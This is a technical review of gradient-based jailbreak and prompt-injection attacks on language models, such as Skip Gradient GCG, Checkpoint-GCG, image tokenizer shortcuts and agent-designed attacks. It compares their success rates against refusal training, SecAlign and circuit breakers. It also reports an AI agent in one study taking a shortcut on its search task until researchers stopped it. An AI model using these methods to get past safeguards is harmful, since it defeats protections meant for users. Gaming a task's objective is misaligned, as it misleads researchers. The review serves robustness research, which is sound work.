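Multiplying out the product gives one term for every route through the network, and the term for a route through *k* modules is scaled by *γᵏ*. With *γ* = 0.5, a route through two modules keeps a quarter of its gradient, and a route through ten keeps about 0.001 of it. Llama 2 has 64 modules, counting attention and MLP separately. Suppose each passes back a tenth as much gradient as its skip connection, and that gradients from different routes don't cancel. The average route, weighted by the gradient it carries, then crosses 64 × 0.1/1.1 ≈ 5.8 modules. Halving the modules' gradient reduces that to 64 × 0.05/1.05 ≈ 3.0, so the gradient flows as it would through a shallower network, although no layers are removed.

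When Wu and colleagues used the method to transfer attacks from DenseNet-201, a deep image classifier, to Inception v3, the success rate rose from 36% to 65%. Their tests on the source model itself are more relevant to explaining the half-model attack, because they involve no transfer. When the attack took a single large step, the surrogate gradient raised the success rate from 72% to 77% on ResNet-152 and from 82% to 88% on DenseNet-201. With ten smaller steps, attacks using either gradient succeeded more than 99% of the time. The surrogate also didn't help when the permitted change was extremely small. So the true gradient was a good guide over short distances, but the surrogate was better over long ones. Every token swap is a long step, so the method is promising for GCG.

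Single-step attacks also worked less well on deeper networks. Their success rate fell from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 and from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss changes more steeply in complex models, so a gradient measured at one point becomes unreliable within a shorter distance. This is some of the more direct evidence that depth can harm a gradient attack when steps are large, although the deeper networks differ in other ways too.

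### Ignoring the switches

Linear backpropagation makes a different change. In a network of rectifiers, the true gradient passes through alternating weight matrices *Wₖ* and masks *Mₖ*, which contain a one for each active unit and a zero for each inactive one:

∇*L* = *W₁M₁W₂M₂* … *W_d* · ∂*L*/∂(output)

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, keep the masks in the forward pass but leave them out of the backward pass from a chosen layer *m* upwards:

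∇*L* ≈ *W₁M₁* … *Wₘ* *Wₘ₊₁* … *W_d* · ∂*L*/∂(output)

The single rectifier that should output 2 is the smallest example. In residual networks, removing the masks would increase the modules' share of the gradient, so the method scales each module's contribution back to its original size.

With VGG-19, another image classifier, as the source model, a single step along this gradient fooled it 92.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the true gradient. When Guo and colleagues removed the same rectifiers from both passes without retraining the network, the success rate fell to 45%. As with BPDA, the attack worked best when the forward pass stayed accurate.

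Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, explain the gain for a two-layer network with random weights. Let *x*\* be the adversarial input that the attack should find and *d* the number of hidden units. On average, the linear gradient is

(*d*/2) · (*x* − *x*\*)

so stepping against it leads straight to *x*\*. The true gradient contains the same term plus another that depends on the angle between *x* and *x*\* and pulls the search off course. The extra term arises because a unit that is off at *x* but on at *x*\* sends back no signal.

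Their experiments on trained classifiers suggest that the linear gradient mainly makes attacks faster. It raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 71% to 98% with five steps, but the linear and ordinary gradients both reached 100% with 500. They scaled the gradients to equal size, so larger steps don't explain the difference. The method doesn't carry over directly to Llama 2, whose smooth units have no masks of ones and zeros to remove. But a GCG attack with a fixed number of steps could likewise benefit from a better direction.

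### Following the progress so far

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, replaced the direction that comes down from the upper layers. Their Intermediate Level Attack starts with a few steps of an ordinary attack, which turn an image *x* into *x*′. If *F* is the output of a chosen middle layer, the change at that layer is

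*v* = *F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)

The attack then looks for a new image *x*″ that moves the layer as far as possible in that direction, by minimising

*L* = −(*F*(*x*″) − *F*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient of this loss with respect to the layer's output is −*v*, so the backward pass can start at the middle layer, as it does in the half-model attack on Llama 2. But here the direction comes from the attack's own early progress instead of a trained probe.

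Huang and colleagues used ResNet-18 as the source and tested the images on a different network, whose accuracy was 44% under the ordinary attack and 28% under theirs. On ResNet-18 itself, using the middle layer that was best for transfer made the attack weaker, leaving accuracy at 7.6% instead of 3.3%. Using a later layer made it stronger, with accuracy at 1.8%. They suggest that the simpler loss is easier to optimise, and that one fixed direction works better near the output because fewer nonlinear steps remain after it.

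### The Skip Gradient Method on Llama 2

*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li et al., 2024) applied two of these methods to GCG. Li and colleagues draw an analogy between transferring image attacks and swapping tokens, since in both cases the available gradient is an imperfect substitute for the information the attacker needs. An attacker transferring images has one model's gradient but needs to know how another model will respond. In token swapping, the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while the attacker needs to know the effect of a large one. A correction that helps with one problem might therefore help with the other.

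They first applied the Skip Gradient Method with *γ* = 0.5 to all 64 modules of the Llama 2 7B chat model. GCG used the same target string, suffix length (20 tokens) and number of steps (500) as before, and still chose among shortlisted swaps by their true loss, so the method could change only the shortlists. On 100 AdvBench requests, the success rate rose from 38% to 62%, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. The match rate, the share of suffixes that made the model produce the exact target string, rose from 54% to 72%. Values of *γ* from 0.3 to 0.9 all helped, so the gain didn't depend on careful tuning.

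When they reduced the gradient from the skip connections instead, both rates fell to 0%. This fits the idea that the short routes carry the useful information, but the drop could be partly numerical. If they also reduced the gradient by half, a route through one module and 63 skip connections would keep only 0.5⁶³, or about 10⁻¹⁹, of its gradient, which half precision could round to zero. Halving the modules' gradient is less likely to cause this, because the short routes lose little. Every route to the suffix crosses at least one attention module, so the gradient along every route is at least halved, but a factor common to all of GCG's scores doesn't affect its choices.

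Li and colleagues also compared the two parts of the gradient at each module, one from the module itself and one from the skip connection. In most modules, the two parts had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in opposing directions. The researchers conclude that the two parts partly cancel, and that reducing one gives the other more effect.

When the two parts of a gradient largely cancel, their sum still gives the true effect of a tiny change, but a small change in either part can alter the sum a lot. Suppose the skip connection contributes (3, 1) and the module (−2.5, 1). The true gradient is (0.5, 2). If the module's part shrinks by a fifth over a real token swap, the sum becomes (1, 1.8), which doubles the first number. With *γ* = 0.5, the sum is (1.75, 1.5), and the same shrinkage moves it only to (2, 1.4). The altered gradient is wrong for tiny changes but much steadier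 over long ones. This may be why it gives GCG better shortlists, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

They did test how much each branch matters to the loss. They changed one random token in an adversarial prompt, recorded the vectors in both branches, and inserted one branch's vector into a run on the original prompt. Replacing the skip connection's vector changed the loss much more than replacing the module's. They take this as support for trusting the skip gradient. But a skip connection carries everything the earlier layers have added to the stream, while a module contributes only its own addition, so replacing the skip connection's vector would probably change the loss more even if both gradients were equally accurate.

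### A failed copy and a working adaptation

Applying the Intermediate Level Attack directly to GCG lowered the match rate from 54% to 44%. The method assumes that movement along the guide, the direction of earlier progress, predicts the loss better than movement along the gradient does. But when Li and colleagues treated all the vectors at a layer of Llama 2 as a single vector, movement along the gradient was the better predictor.

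They then looked at each position separately at the middle layer. At the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first word of its reply, the gradient was the better predictor. At the later target tokens they examined, the guide was better. They therefore replaced the gradient at just one position, the first token of the target string, and left it unchanged everywhere else. If *h*(start) and *h*(now) are the vectors there for the initial suffix and the current one, and *g* is the true gradient, the replacement is

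*g*′ = (‖*g*‖ / ‖*v*‖) · *v*, with *v* = *h*(start) − *h*(now)

The subtraction gives a vector from the current point back to the starting point because a gradient points toward higher loss. The scaling gives this vector the same length as the gradient it replaces. The attack updates the guide at each step, so it doesn't need a separate preliminary attack. This version raised the match rate to 70% and the success rate to 59%, and it helped at every layer tested.

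The table gives success rates for both changes on four chat models. In every row except the first, GCG tested only 20 swaps per step on the Llama 2 and Mistral models and 160 on Phi-3.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings (512 swaps per step) | 44% | 40% | 92% | 61% |
| GCG, fewer swaps | 38% | 33% | 74% | 59% |
| With the module gradient halved | 62% | 43% | 88% | 64% |
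| With the guide at one position | 59% | 48% | 80% | 61% |
| With both changes | 68% | 52% | 93% | 68% |

On Llama 2 7B, the combined method succeeded more often than default GCG and took 3 minutes per suffix instead of 85. On Mistral, the two succeeded equally often, so the better gradient mainly saved the computation GCG would otherwise spend testing extra swaps. On Llama 2, it did more than save computation, since testing 25 times as many swaps recovered only 6 of the 30 points that the combined method gained.

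Those figures come from only 100 requests per model, but a second experiment makes luck a less likely explanation. The researchers optimised a single suffix on 10 requests, tested it on the other 510 in AdvBench, and repeated this ten times. On Llama 2 7B, the average success rate rose from 27% to 60%, and the worst run's rate rose from 0.4% to 35%.

Changing the gradient did not fix the objective, because a model can produce the target string without giving a harmful reply. The combined method made Llama 2 7B produce the exact target string for 87 of the 100 requests, but the HarmBench classifier labeled only 68 replies harmful. The attack therefore failed in at least 19 cases where the search had produced the target string.

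The 13B model also complicates any explanation based on depth. It has more long routes to suppress because it has 40 layers instead of 32, but halving the module gradient added only 10 points, compared with 24 on the smaller model. If long routes were the main obstacle, the deeper model should have gained at least as much, other things being equal.

### Reading the correlation figure

To find out why the direct copy failed, Li and colleagues measured how well the gradient at each layer of Llama 2 7B predicts the loss. They took a prompt that GCG had already optimised, computed the gradient at a layer, and then randomly changed the suffix tokens many times. For each new prompt, they recorded the layer's vectors and the true loss. They then correlated the loss with the vectors' projection onto the original gradient. The correlation was above 0.8 in every layer after the 14th and lower in earlier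 layers. When they projected the vectors onto the guide instead, it never exceeded 0.5.

The gradient therefore stays informative after passing back through more than half the model, even for changes as large as token swaps. It then becomes less informative on its way to the prompt, for at least two possible reasons. The lower layers may respond especially nonlinearly to token swaps, or errors may build up with every layer the gradient crosses, becoming serious after about 18 layers wherever those layers are. The figure can't distinguish between these explanations because the loss is always at the top, so a gradient that has reached layer 5 has both entered the lower layers and crossed 27 others.

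The half-model attack removes layers 17 to 32, where the gradient already predicts the loss well, and keeps the layers where it doesn't. If the lower layers themselves make the gradient unreliable, removing the upper ones doesn't fix the problem, and the attack's success needs another explanation. If the gradient is unreliable because it has passed through many layers, one that starts at layer 16 should still be fairly accurate when it reaches the prompt. Repeating the measurement with a probe at layer 16 would show which reading is right. If the gradient still predicts the probe's score poorly at layer 5, the lower layers are the problem.

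Even the high correlations need some caution, because the gradient could predict the loss very well at layer 16 and still rank the available tokens badly. GCG needs the gradient to be accurate at the suffix tokens themselves, at the bottom of the model. At the middle layer, the correlation was very weak at the suffix's own positions, so the strong result for the whole layer must come from later positions, to which attention has already carried the suffix's influence.

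### Shortcuts around an image tokenizer

Surrogate gradients are harder to avoid when a language model turns images into tokens. Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, whereas MiniGPT-4 keeps images as continuous vectors. Chameleon rounds each vector from its image encoder to one of these tokens, and this rounding has no useful derivative.

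Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, trained a small two-layer network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate this step. One version maps each encoder vector directly to an embedding for the language model. The other maps it to proportions over the image vocabulary, and the model receives the embeddings blended in those proportions. The attack adjusts the pixels for 500 steps to make the model more likely to begin its response by complying.

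| Shortcut | ASR with the shortcut in the forward pass | ASR with the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to embeddings | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Blend of vocabulary entries | 71.3% | 47.5% |

The first column gives success rates against an altered model, because the shortcut is still in place when the model reads the finished image. Rando and colleagues compare these rates with GCG's 63.8% on the same 80 requests and conclude that image attacks outperform text attacks. With Chameleon's own tokenizer, the better image attack reached only 47.5%, so the conclusion holds only for an attacker who can insert the shortcut into the running model. The direct version fell to zero because it had found vectors that worked in the continuous space but that the tokenizer didn't preserve. This shows why BPDA keeps the real layer in the forward pass. Blends did better, probably because they stay closer to what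 the real tokenizer can produce.

The blending network also had a flat-gradient problem. It had learned its task so well that it put nearly all the weight on one token, which left almost no gradient for the others. Dividing its scores by a temperature of 6 raised the success rate from 13% to 71% with the shortcut in place, and from zero to 47.5% with the real tokenizer. At a temperature of 10, the success rate with the real tokenizer fell back to zero.

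### Changing the gradient without the goal

The half-model attack on Llama 2 changes both the goal and the gradient's path. Li and colleagues changed only the backward pass, keeping the same goal and the same way of choosing among tested swaps. Their gain from 38% to 62% therefore shows that, at least with a small search budget, part of Llama 2's resistance to GCG came from the gradient. Geisler and colleagues had shown that a better goal helps even when the swaps are random, so both the goal and the gradient can matter.

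Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, found that the same change to the gradient helps suffixes transfer. They optimised suffixes on Vicuna 7B with *γ* = 0.8 and tried them on other models. For suffixes optimised on several requests at once, the change raised the average success rate over two runs from 50.5% to 70% on Pythia 12B and from 10.5% to 48.5% on Stable-Vicuna 13B. The half-model attack also depends on transfer, so a gradient that relies less on long routes could also help its suffixes transfer. In Wang and colleagues' tests on image transformers, transfer was especially sensitive to how much they reduced the attention gradient.

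Two attacks from 2026 also depart from the true gradient. The agent-designed attack in the *Claudini* benchmark alters the backward pass, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces it with a linear map. But the map is mainly meant for speed and is still meant to approximate the true gradient, so it should have some of the same faults.

An experimenter could also use the Skip Gradient Method to test the half-model result directly. On Llama 2, GCG fooled a probe on top of all 32 layers only about 20% of the time. The test would repeat that attack with the module gradient halved, keeping the probe, the loss and the number of steps the same. If the success rate rose toward the half-model attack's 70%, the long routes through the upper layers would be the likely obstacle. If it stayed near 20%, a saturated probe would be a more likely cause, because reweighting the routes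 can't help when the gradient is already zero at the output.

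## Testing refusal-trained models for masked gradients

Halving part of the backward pass makes Llama 2 easier to attack, so its true gradient is not the best guide for an attack. On an image classifier, this result would be a good reason to run the standard checks for gradient masking. Each check compares two attacks, one of which should do better if the gradient is sound. When the other does better on images, a faulty gradient is the likely cause, because a search over pixels can take steps as small as it needs. A search over tokens has to swap whole tokens, so it may get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves, even if the gradient is accurate.

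### Transfer against direct attack

A direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one. On Llama 2, however, the transferred half-model attack did better, and a related kind of training has produced a more extreme reversal. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, studied models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email the model is processing. This training teaches a model to ignore some instructions rather than to decline harmful requests, but developers test it with the same attack, GCG.

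The researchers wanted one suffix that would make Meta-SecAlign-8B, a defended version of Llama 3.1, obey hidden instructions in many different prompts. After 5,000 steps of GCG on that model, they had a suffix that worked on none of the ten prompts used in the search and none of 198 others. A suffix they had optimised on Llama 3 8B with an earlier version of the defence worked unchanged on Meta-SecAlign-8B 63.9% of the time.

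By the standards of image research, that looks like severe masking. But the borrowed suffix came from a different kind of search, which had worked through intermediate versions of the related model. Starting from that suffix, five steps of ordinary GCG on Meta-SecAlign-8B produced one that worked on all ten training prompts and 78.3% of the others. GCG evidently works on the defended model if it starts near a solution. Borrowing also has limits, since suffixes from defended Mistral and Qwen models never transferred.

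Direct attacks work better in some other cases. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked to some extent on the 13-billion-parameter version, but searching separately on each model worked best.

### Random search and its template

A search that uses the gradient should also beat one that ignores it. In the same paper, random search had a 100% success rate on Llama 2 7B, where GCG had reached 54%. Random search changes a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix and keeps the change if the first word of a compliant reply becomes more likely. It also benefits from a handwritten template that adds rules about how to answer, and sometimes from starting with a suffix that worked on an easier request.

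| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and a successful suffix as the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 48–50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| R2D2 7B | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2 7B, different template | 90% | 100% | – |

The template alone never jailbroke either Llama model, although it may have made the search much easier. On R2D2, a model trained against GCG suffixes, the choice of template mattered far more than the search. Switching to a template with an example of an unsafe answer produced a 90% success rate before any search began.

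GCG reached 54% without this template or a starting suffix from an easier request, so we can infer little about gradients by comparing that figure with 100%. Running GCG with the same template and starting suffixes would be a much better test.

### The same search without the gradient

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, dropped the template. Their method, RAILS, repeatedly tries a batch of random token swaps and keeps the best suffix, which is close to GCG without the gradient. RAILS reached 90.2% on Llama 2, compared with 43.9% for GCG, and 92.7% on Llama 3, compared with 9% for GCG.

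The winner, RAILS, again had other advantages. It stores every suffix it has scored. At the end it picks 100 varied ones, generates full replies, and discards the suffixes whose replies a classifier considers harmless. It then gets up to 20 tries on the final test. When Nurlanov and colleagues removed these extras and gave both methods 250,000 evaluations on Llama 2, RAILS succeeded 42% of the time and GCG 45%, with error margins of 4 and 5 points. Restoring the stored suffixes and a stricter loss raised RAILS to 78% with a single final try. The stricter loss contributed little, so nearly all the gain came from checking whether whole replies were harmful, which an attacker could also do after running GCG.

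A tie still counts against the gradient's usefulness, because GCG without a useful gradient would be little more than a random search. But in *Functional Homotopy* (2024), GCG jailbroke Llama 2 on 63.5% of requests after 1,000 iterations, compared with 37.5% for random search. GCG also did far better than random search at forcing Llama 2 to produce random tokens. BEAST, another gradient-free method, scored 0% on Llama 2 in the comparison by Nurlanov and colleagues, so ignoring the gradient doesn't guarantee success.

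Llama 3 is the case most worth checking because the gap between 92.7% and 9% is so large and the equal-budget comparison covered only Llama 2. But the 9% figure comes from an earlier publication, and Geisler and colleagues measured 35% for ordinary GCG on the same model with different requests, so a weak baseline probably explains some of the gap.

*Functional Homotopy* also reports that the gradient ranked individual swaps barely better than random on all four models tested. Two of them, Vicuna and Mistral, are easy to jailbreak, so poor ranking is not limited to models that are hard to jailbreak. This is consistent with GCG's lead over random search on Llama 2, because a slight edge at each step can add up over 1,000 steps.

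Gradient-free search can also help to distinguish difficulty caused by masked gradients from difficulty that has other causes. If refusal training only made the gradient less useful, Llama 2 would be as easy to attack as Vicuna with a gradient-free search. RAILS, one such search, needed an average of 12 iterations for its first success on Vicuna and 173 on Llama 2. Meta's training therefore seems to have made successful suffixes rarer or harder to reach, whether or not it also masked the gradient.

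### Removing the limits

When an attack can change an image without limit and still sometimes fails, that is strong evidence of masking. For language models, the closest equivalent is an embedding-space attack, which reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2 by a lenient measure. Prefilling removes a different limit by letting the attacker write the first words of the model's reply. Combined with the handwritten template, it succeeded without any search on every request for all the 2023 and 2024 Claude models researchers tried it on. Claude 2.1 needed up to 100 restarts, and the judge wrongly counted several failed attempts on that model as successes.

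We can learn little about token search from either attack, because neither has to find tokens. Even an unlimited attacker isn't guaranteed to succeed with ordinary text, because the harmful request stays in the prompt and a model could in principle refuse it whatever words surround it.

The random-token task in *Claudini* restores the guarantee because the 15-token input can hold the ten-token target. An AI agent in the study, running on GPT-5.5, found this within eight attempts. It started the search with the target already in the input and reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers told it to stop because they wanted better search methods, not a shortcut.

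The strongest published method had a loss of 4.02 on the same task. If these losses are averages per token, as their size suggests, the shortcut gave a typical target token a probability of about 96%, and the published method gave it about 2%. So a good token search can fail badly on a problem that certainly has a solution. On an image classifier, a failure like this would be close to proof of masking. But with text, it happens even when the prompt contains nothing to refuse, so a similar failure on a harmful request can't simply be attributed to refusal training.

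A looser limit, such as a longer allowed suffix, should also help an attacker. As expected, RAILS did best on Llama 2 with suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues saw the opposite with a suffix meant for many prompts, which worked on 75.3% of new prompts at 20 tokens but only 45.5% at 30. The longer suffix still worked on every prompt used in the search, so the likely cause is overfitting. Testing whether extra length helps therefore makes sense only on the prompts that the attacker optimised against.

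### More steps or stepping stones

More steps should help too. Yang and colleagues tested this on two defences against prompt injection. StruQ fine-tunes a model on examples of correct behaviour, while SecAlign trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The hidden instruction told the model to print the word "Hacked", and they used GCG to search for a separate suffix for each of 50 prompts.

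| Model | Defence | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, larger budget | GCG through checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | SecAlign | 32% | 32% | 84% |

For each prompt, the larger budget allowed as many steps as the attack in the last column used, an average of about 3,000 in a smaller test on Llama 3 with SecAlign. On that model, the extra steps produced only three more successes out of 50. The researchers stopped any run whose best loss had not improved for 250 steps, so some runs probably ended early, though a plateau that long suggests the search was stuck.

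Extra steps helped against StruQ, especially when the attacker needed one suffix for many prompts. On Llama 3, the success rate on new prompts rose from zero to 74.2% against StruQ but stayed at zero against SecAlign. Training on rejected replies may push the probability of obeying a hidden instruction so low that the usual starting suffix is much further from success, but this is a guess that the experiments did not test.

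The attack in the last column, Checkpoint-GCG, uses copies of the model that the developer saved during fine-tuning. It first attacks the undefended model, which is easy. It then uses GCG to adapt the successful suffix to a slightly later copy, and repeats this through about 100 copies until it reaches the finished model. Each small change in the weights tends to make the suffix less effective, but a limited number of GCG steps usually restores its effectiveness. When the researchers started from a row of exclamation marks at each copy, GCG had some success on the early copies but almost none on later ones.

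The attack succeeded more often when the copies were more closely spaced. In tests on 20 prompts, its success rate was 20% with five copies, 45% with 12, 90% with 29 and 100% with 64. An outsider can run the attack without the developer's files. The researchers mixed the weights of the undefended and defended models in 51 proportions and used the mixtures as intermediate steps, which succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts.

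*Functional Homotopy* applies the same idea to refusal training. It fine-tunes a refusal-trained model until it complies, saving copies along the way, and then attacks the copies in reverse order, ending with the original. On Llama 2, this succeeded on 99.5% of requests after 1,000 iterations, while direct GCG reached 63.5%. Suffixes therefore exist for almost all of those requests, but direct GCG failed to find one for more than a third of the requests.

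Masking would also require the gradient to be useless for finding these suffixes. One of Yang and colleagues' smaller experiments is very informative on this point. They repeated the attack on Llama 3 with SecAlign, this time using BEAST, a method that doesn't use gradients. It succeeded on none of 20 prompts when they attacked the finished model directly, and on 80% when they went through the saved copies.

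BEAST doesn't use gradients, so a masked gradient can't explain why it failed from the usual starting suffix. GCG, which does use gradients, also failed from there, and both attacks succeeded from a better starting point. The simplest explanation is that small changes to the usual suffix make almost no progress, however the attacker chooses them. The gradient could also be poor, but a poor gradient isn't needed to explain these failures.

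### What stronger optimisers do to the gap

If direct attacks mainly suffer from weak search, better search should close the gap without stepping stones or truncated models. On Llama 2, it largely has. *TAO-Attack* reports a 100% success rate on AdvBench requests, the same as the full method of Jia and colleagues, compared with 54% for ordinary GCG and 56% for GCG with momentum. Both methods that reached 100% searched through all 32 layers.

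These attacks also changed the goal. TAO-Attack first penalises refusals that follow the target string. Once the model produces something close to that string, the attack penalises the model's current harmless continuation to push it toward a different one. Jia and colleagues put harmful guidance into the target and started difficult searches from suffixes that had worked on easier requests. The 100% success rate shows that attacking half of Llama 2, at 70%, has no lasting advantage over attacking the whole. Because of these other changes, it can't show that GCG's gradient was already fine. The half-model attack might improve with similar changes, so it would be worth comparing the two attacks with those changes made to both.

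*Claudini* changes the search but keeps the same goal. An AI agent gets the code and results of 33 published attacks, writes a new variant, tests it with a set amount of computation, and uses the score to design the next one. The researchers ran this loop against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, to try to make it label harmful requests as safe.

On 40 requests the agent had not seen, the best published method, Li and colleagues' version of GCG built on surrogate gradients, succeeded 47.5% of the time. Methods from two independent runs with Claude Opus 4.6 reached 75% and 80%. The model and the target string were the same throughout, so the extra successes came from the search. Someone who tested this model with each of the 33 published attacks would still have greatly overestimated its robustness.

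The agents mostly recombined existing ideas. For example, Claude's best method for random tokens combines Hu and colleagues' search with a mild form of the Skip Gradient Method. Most of the new ideas were ways to get a stuck search moving again, which suggests that the searches were getting stuck. One variant, for instance, changes a few tokens at random when progress stops, refines the result and keeps it if it is better.

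Tuning also matters. An automated search over the settings of the published attacks lowered the best loss on random tokens from 4.02 to 2.45 without any new algorithm, and the agents reached about 0.25. So when a partial attack is compared with GCG at its default settings, the direct attack still has a lot of room to improve.

The agents' methods also did well on Meta-SecAlign-8B, where 5,000 steps of GCG had found no suffix for many prompts. The best methods by Claude and by Kimi K2.6, another agent, succeeded on 84% and 92% of prompts without using any saved copies of the model. Their task was easier because they could use a different suffix for each prompt, but Checkpoint-GCG also used separate suffixes when it achieved a similar 88% on Llama 3 with the earlier defence. Using saved copies as stepping stones therefore seems to be only one way to make up for a weak search.

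Newer models have the same problem. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine jailbreak attacks on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that a model can be very good at refusing plain harmful requests without being robust to jailbreaks.

### The control without refusal training

Using GCG to force arbitrary text from a model without refusal training would help show how much of GCG's difficulty that training created. If GCG has just as much difficulty with this control, the obstacle is the search.

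Existing results provide part of this control. Older optimisers missed most of the known solutions on GPT-2, which had no refusal training, and the random-token results suggest the same problem with modern methods. But although the random-token task gives the model nothing to refuse, the Qwen model in those tests was instruction-tuned, so refusal was still present in the model.

Other results show that training itself makes models much harder to attack. GCG made undefended models print "Hacked" 98% to 100% of the time, but models with SecAlign only 6% to 32% of the time. The undefended figure overstates GCG's effect, because the hidden instruction already asks for that word and the suffix only has to help the model obey. Hu and colleagues' comparison of Vicuna and Llama 2 is better because it tested GCG on the same requests for both, but those models differ in more than refusal training.

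Refusal training could make successful suffixes rarer and harder to reach, or it could make the gradient a worse guide to them. None of these comparisons separates the two effects. An experiment could do so by running GCG and random search, with equal budgets, on a base model and its refusal-trained version. It should also include harmless target strings with known solutions, found by brute force as in the GPT-2 tests, to show whether any effect is confined to refusals.

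Suppose GCG solves 80% of the tests on the base model and random search solves 40%. If both rates halve after refusal training, to 40% and 20%, the problem has become harder but the gradient is still useful. If GCG falls to 40% while random search stays at 40%, training has masked the gradient.

Published results compare GCG with random search on Llama 2 after refusal training, but they disagree. GCG led by 26 points in *Functional Homotopy* and by 3 points, well within the error, in the tests by Nurlanov and colleagues. A 26-point lead is hard to reconcile with a gradient that carries no information, while a tie would fit masking quite well. Neither result can show whether refusal training shrank GCG's lead without results from the same two searches on the base model.

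## What the image record predicts for refusal training and the defences built on it

If language models follow the pattern of image classifiers, a stronger attack should lower any robustness figure measured with a weak one. A defence that only makes successful inputs harder to find should fail once someone designs an attack for it, as most of the nine conference defences did in 2018. Training against strong attacks should bring a real improvement, but many inputs should still succeed.

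Ordinary refusal training has already followed the same pattern. Reported attack success rates against Llama 2 rose from 22% for one direct search to 100% for several later ones, though the model's weights stayed the same. Developers have since built further defences on top of refusal training and published success rates for them that other researchers can test.

### Circuit breakers

Refusal training teaches a model to decline, but the ability to give a harmful answer remains, and a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal to reach it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the ability itself. They kept a frozen copy of a refusal-trained model and fine-tuned a second copy on two sets of text. If *h* is the frozen copy's internal vector at some layer and *h*′ is the fine-tuned copy's, the losses are

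*L*(harmful text) = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′))

*L*(harmless text) = ‖*h* − *h*′‖

The harmful-text loss reaches zero when the new vector is perpendicular to the old one, so the later layers no longer receive the input they need to continue a harmful answer. The harmless-text loss keeps the vectors for harmless text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text loss and ends with equal weight on both. A model trained this way often switches to gibberish when it starts to write something harmful.

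Neither loss refers to any particular attack, so Zou and colleagues expected the protection to work against attacks they had not trained on. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%, and the average over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on a standard test of conversation barely changed.

One of those conditions was an embedding-space attack, which Zou and colleagues call "unrealistically strong". It succeeded 80.4% of the time on the original model but only 9.6% with circuit breakers. Such a low success rate for an attack without limits is suspicious, as it is on images. Every text prompt is also a sequence of embedding vectors, so an attacker who can freely choose enough vectors can always do at least as well as one who has to use words. If text attacks later did much better than 9.6%, the embedding attack either used too few vectors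 or failed to find good ones.

Text attacks did better. GCG reached 23% with the REINFORCE goal, and even the ordinary target-string attack reached 14% once Geisler and colleagues replaced its standard opening with one chosen to suit the model. They say their results agree with those of the embedding-space attacks Schwinn and Geisler tried on circuit breakers in 2024.

Human testers did better still in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The testers were experienced and had up to 30 minutes per request, using an ordinary chat window with no access to weights or probabilities. Up to three of them tried each of 240 HarmBench requests. Other people checked the successes, and GPT-4o then discarded some they had approved. The testers got harmful answers to 51.7% of the requests, compared with 8.3% for six automated attacks combined.

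*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest success rate, with an attack that succeeded on every HarmBench request tested. A second language model wrote a prompt, read the reply and a score, and tried again, five times per session. Reinforcement learning then adjusted that model's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
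|---|---|---|
| GCG, original evaluation | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Free embedding vectors, original evaluation | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| GCG, later evaluation | 35% | 2% |
| GCG with the REINFORCE goal | 73% | 23% |
| People, over several turns | – | 51.7% |
| Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | – | 100% |

The rows use different selections of HarmBench requests and different judges, so small gaps between their results mean little. The rise from 2% to 100% is far too large for those differences in requests and judges to explain.

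Geisler and colleagues made an attack on models protected by circuit breakers work ten times as often by changing its goal, while still using the model's true gradient. Circuit breakers therefore did not remove the vulnerability, but it is less clear that they hid it by masking gradients. A protected model can produce the target string and then become incoherent, so at least part of the problem was the attack's original goal.

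The defence also gave some protection against attackers with limited resources. The same REINFORCE attack succeeded on 73% of requests against the undefended model and 23% against the protected one. Even when the attack started from harmful replies by the undefended model, it succeeded on only half of the requests for which such replies existed. The defence would not have stopped an attacker with the resources of Nasr and colleagues.

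### The price in refusals

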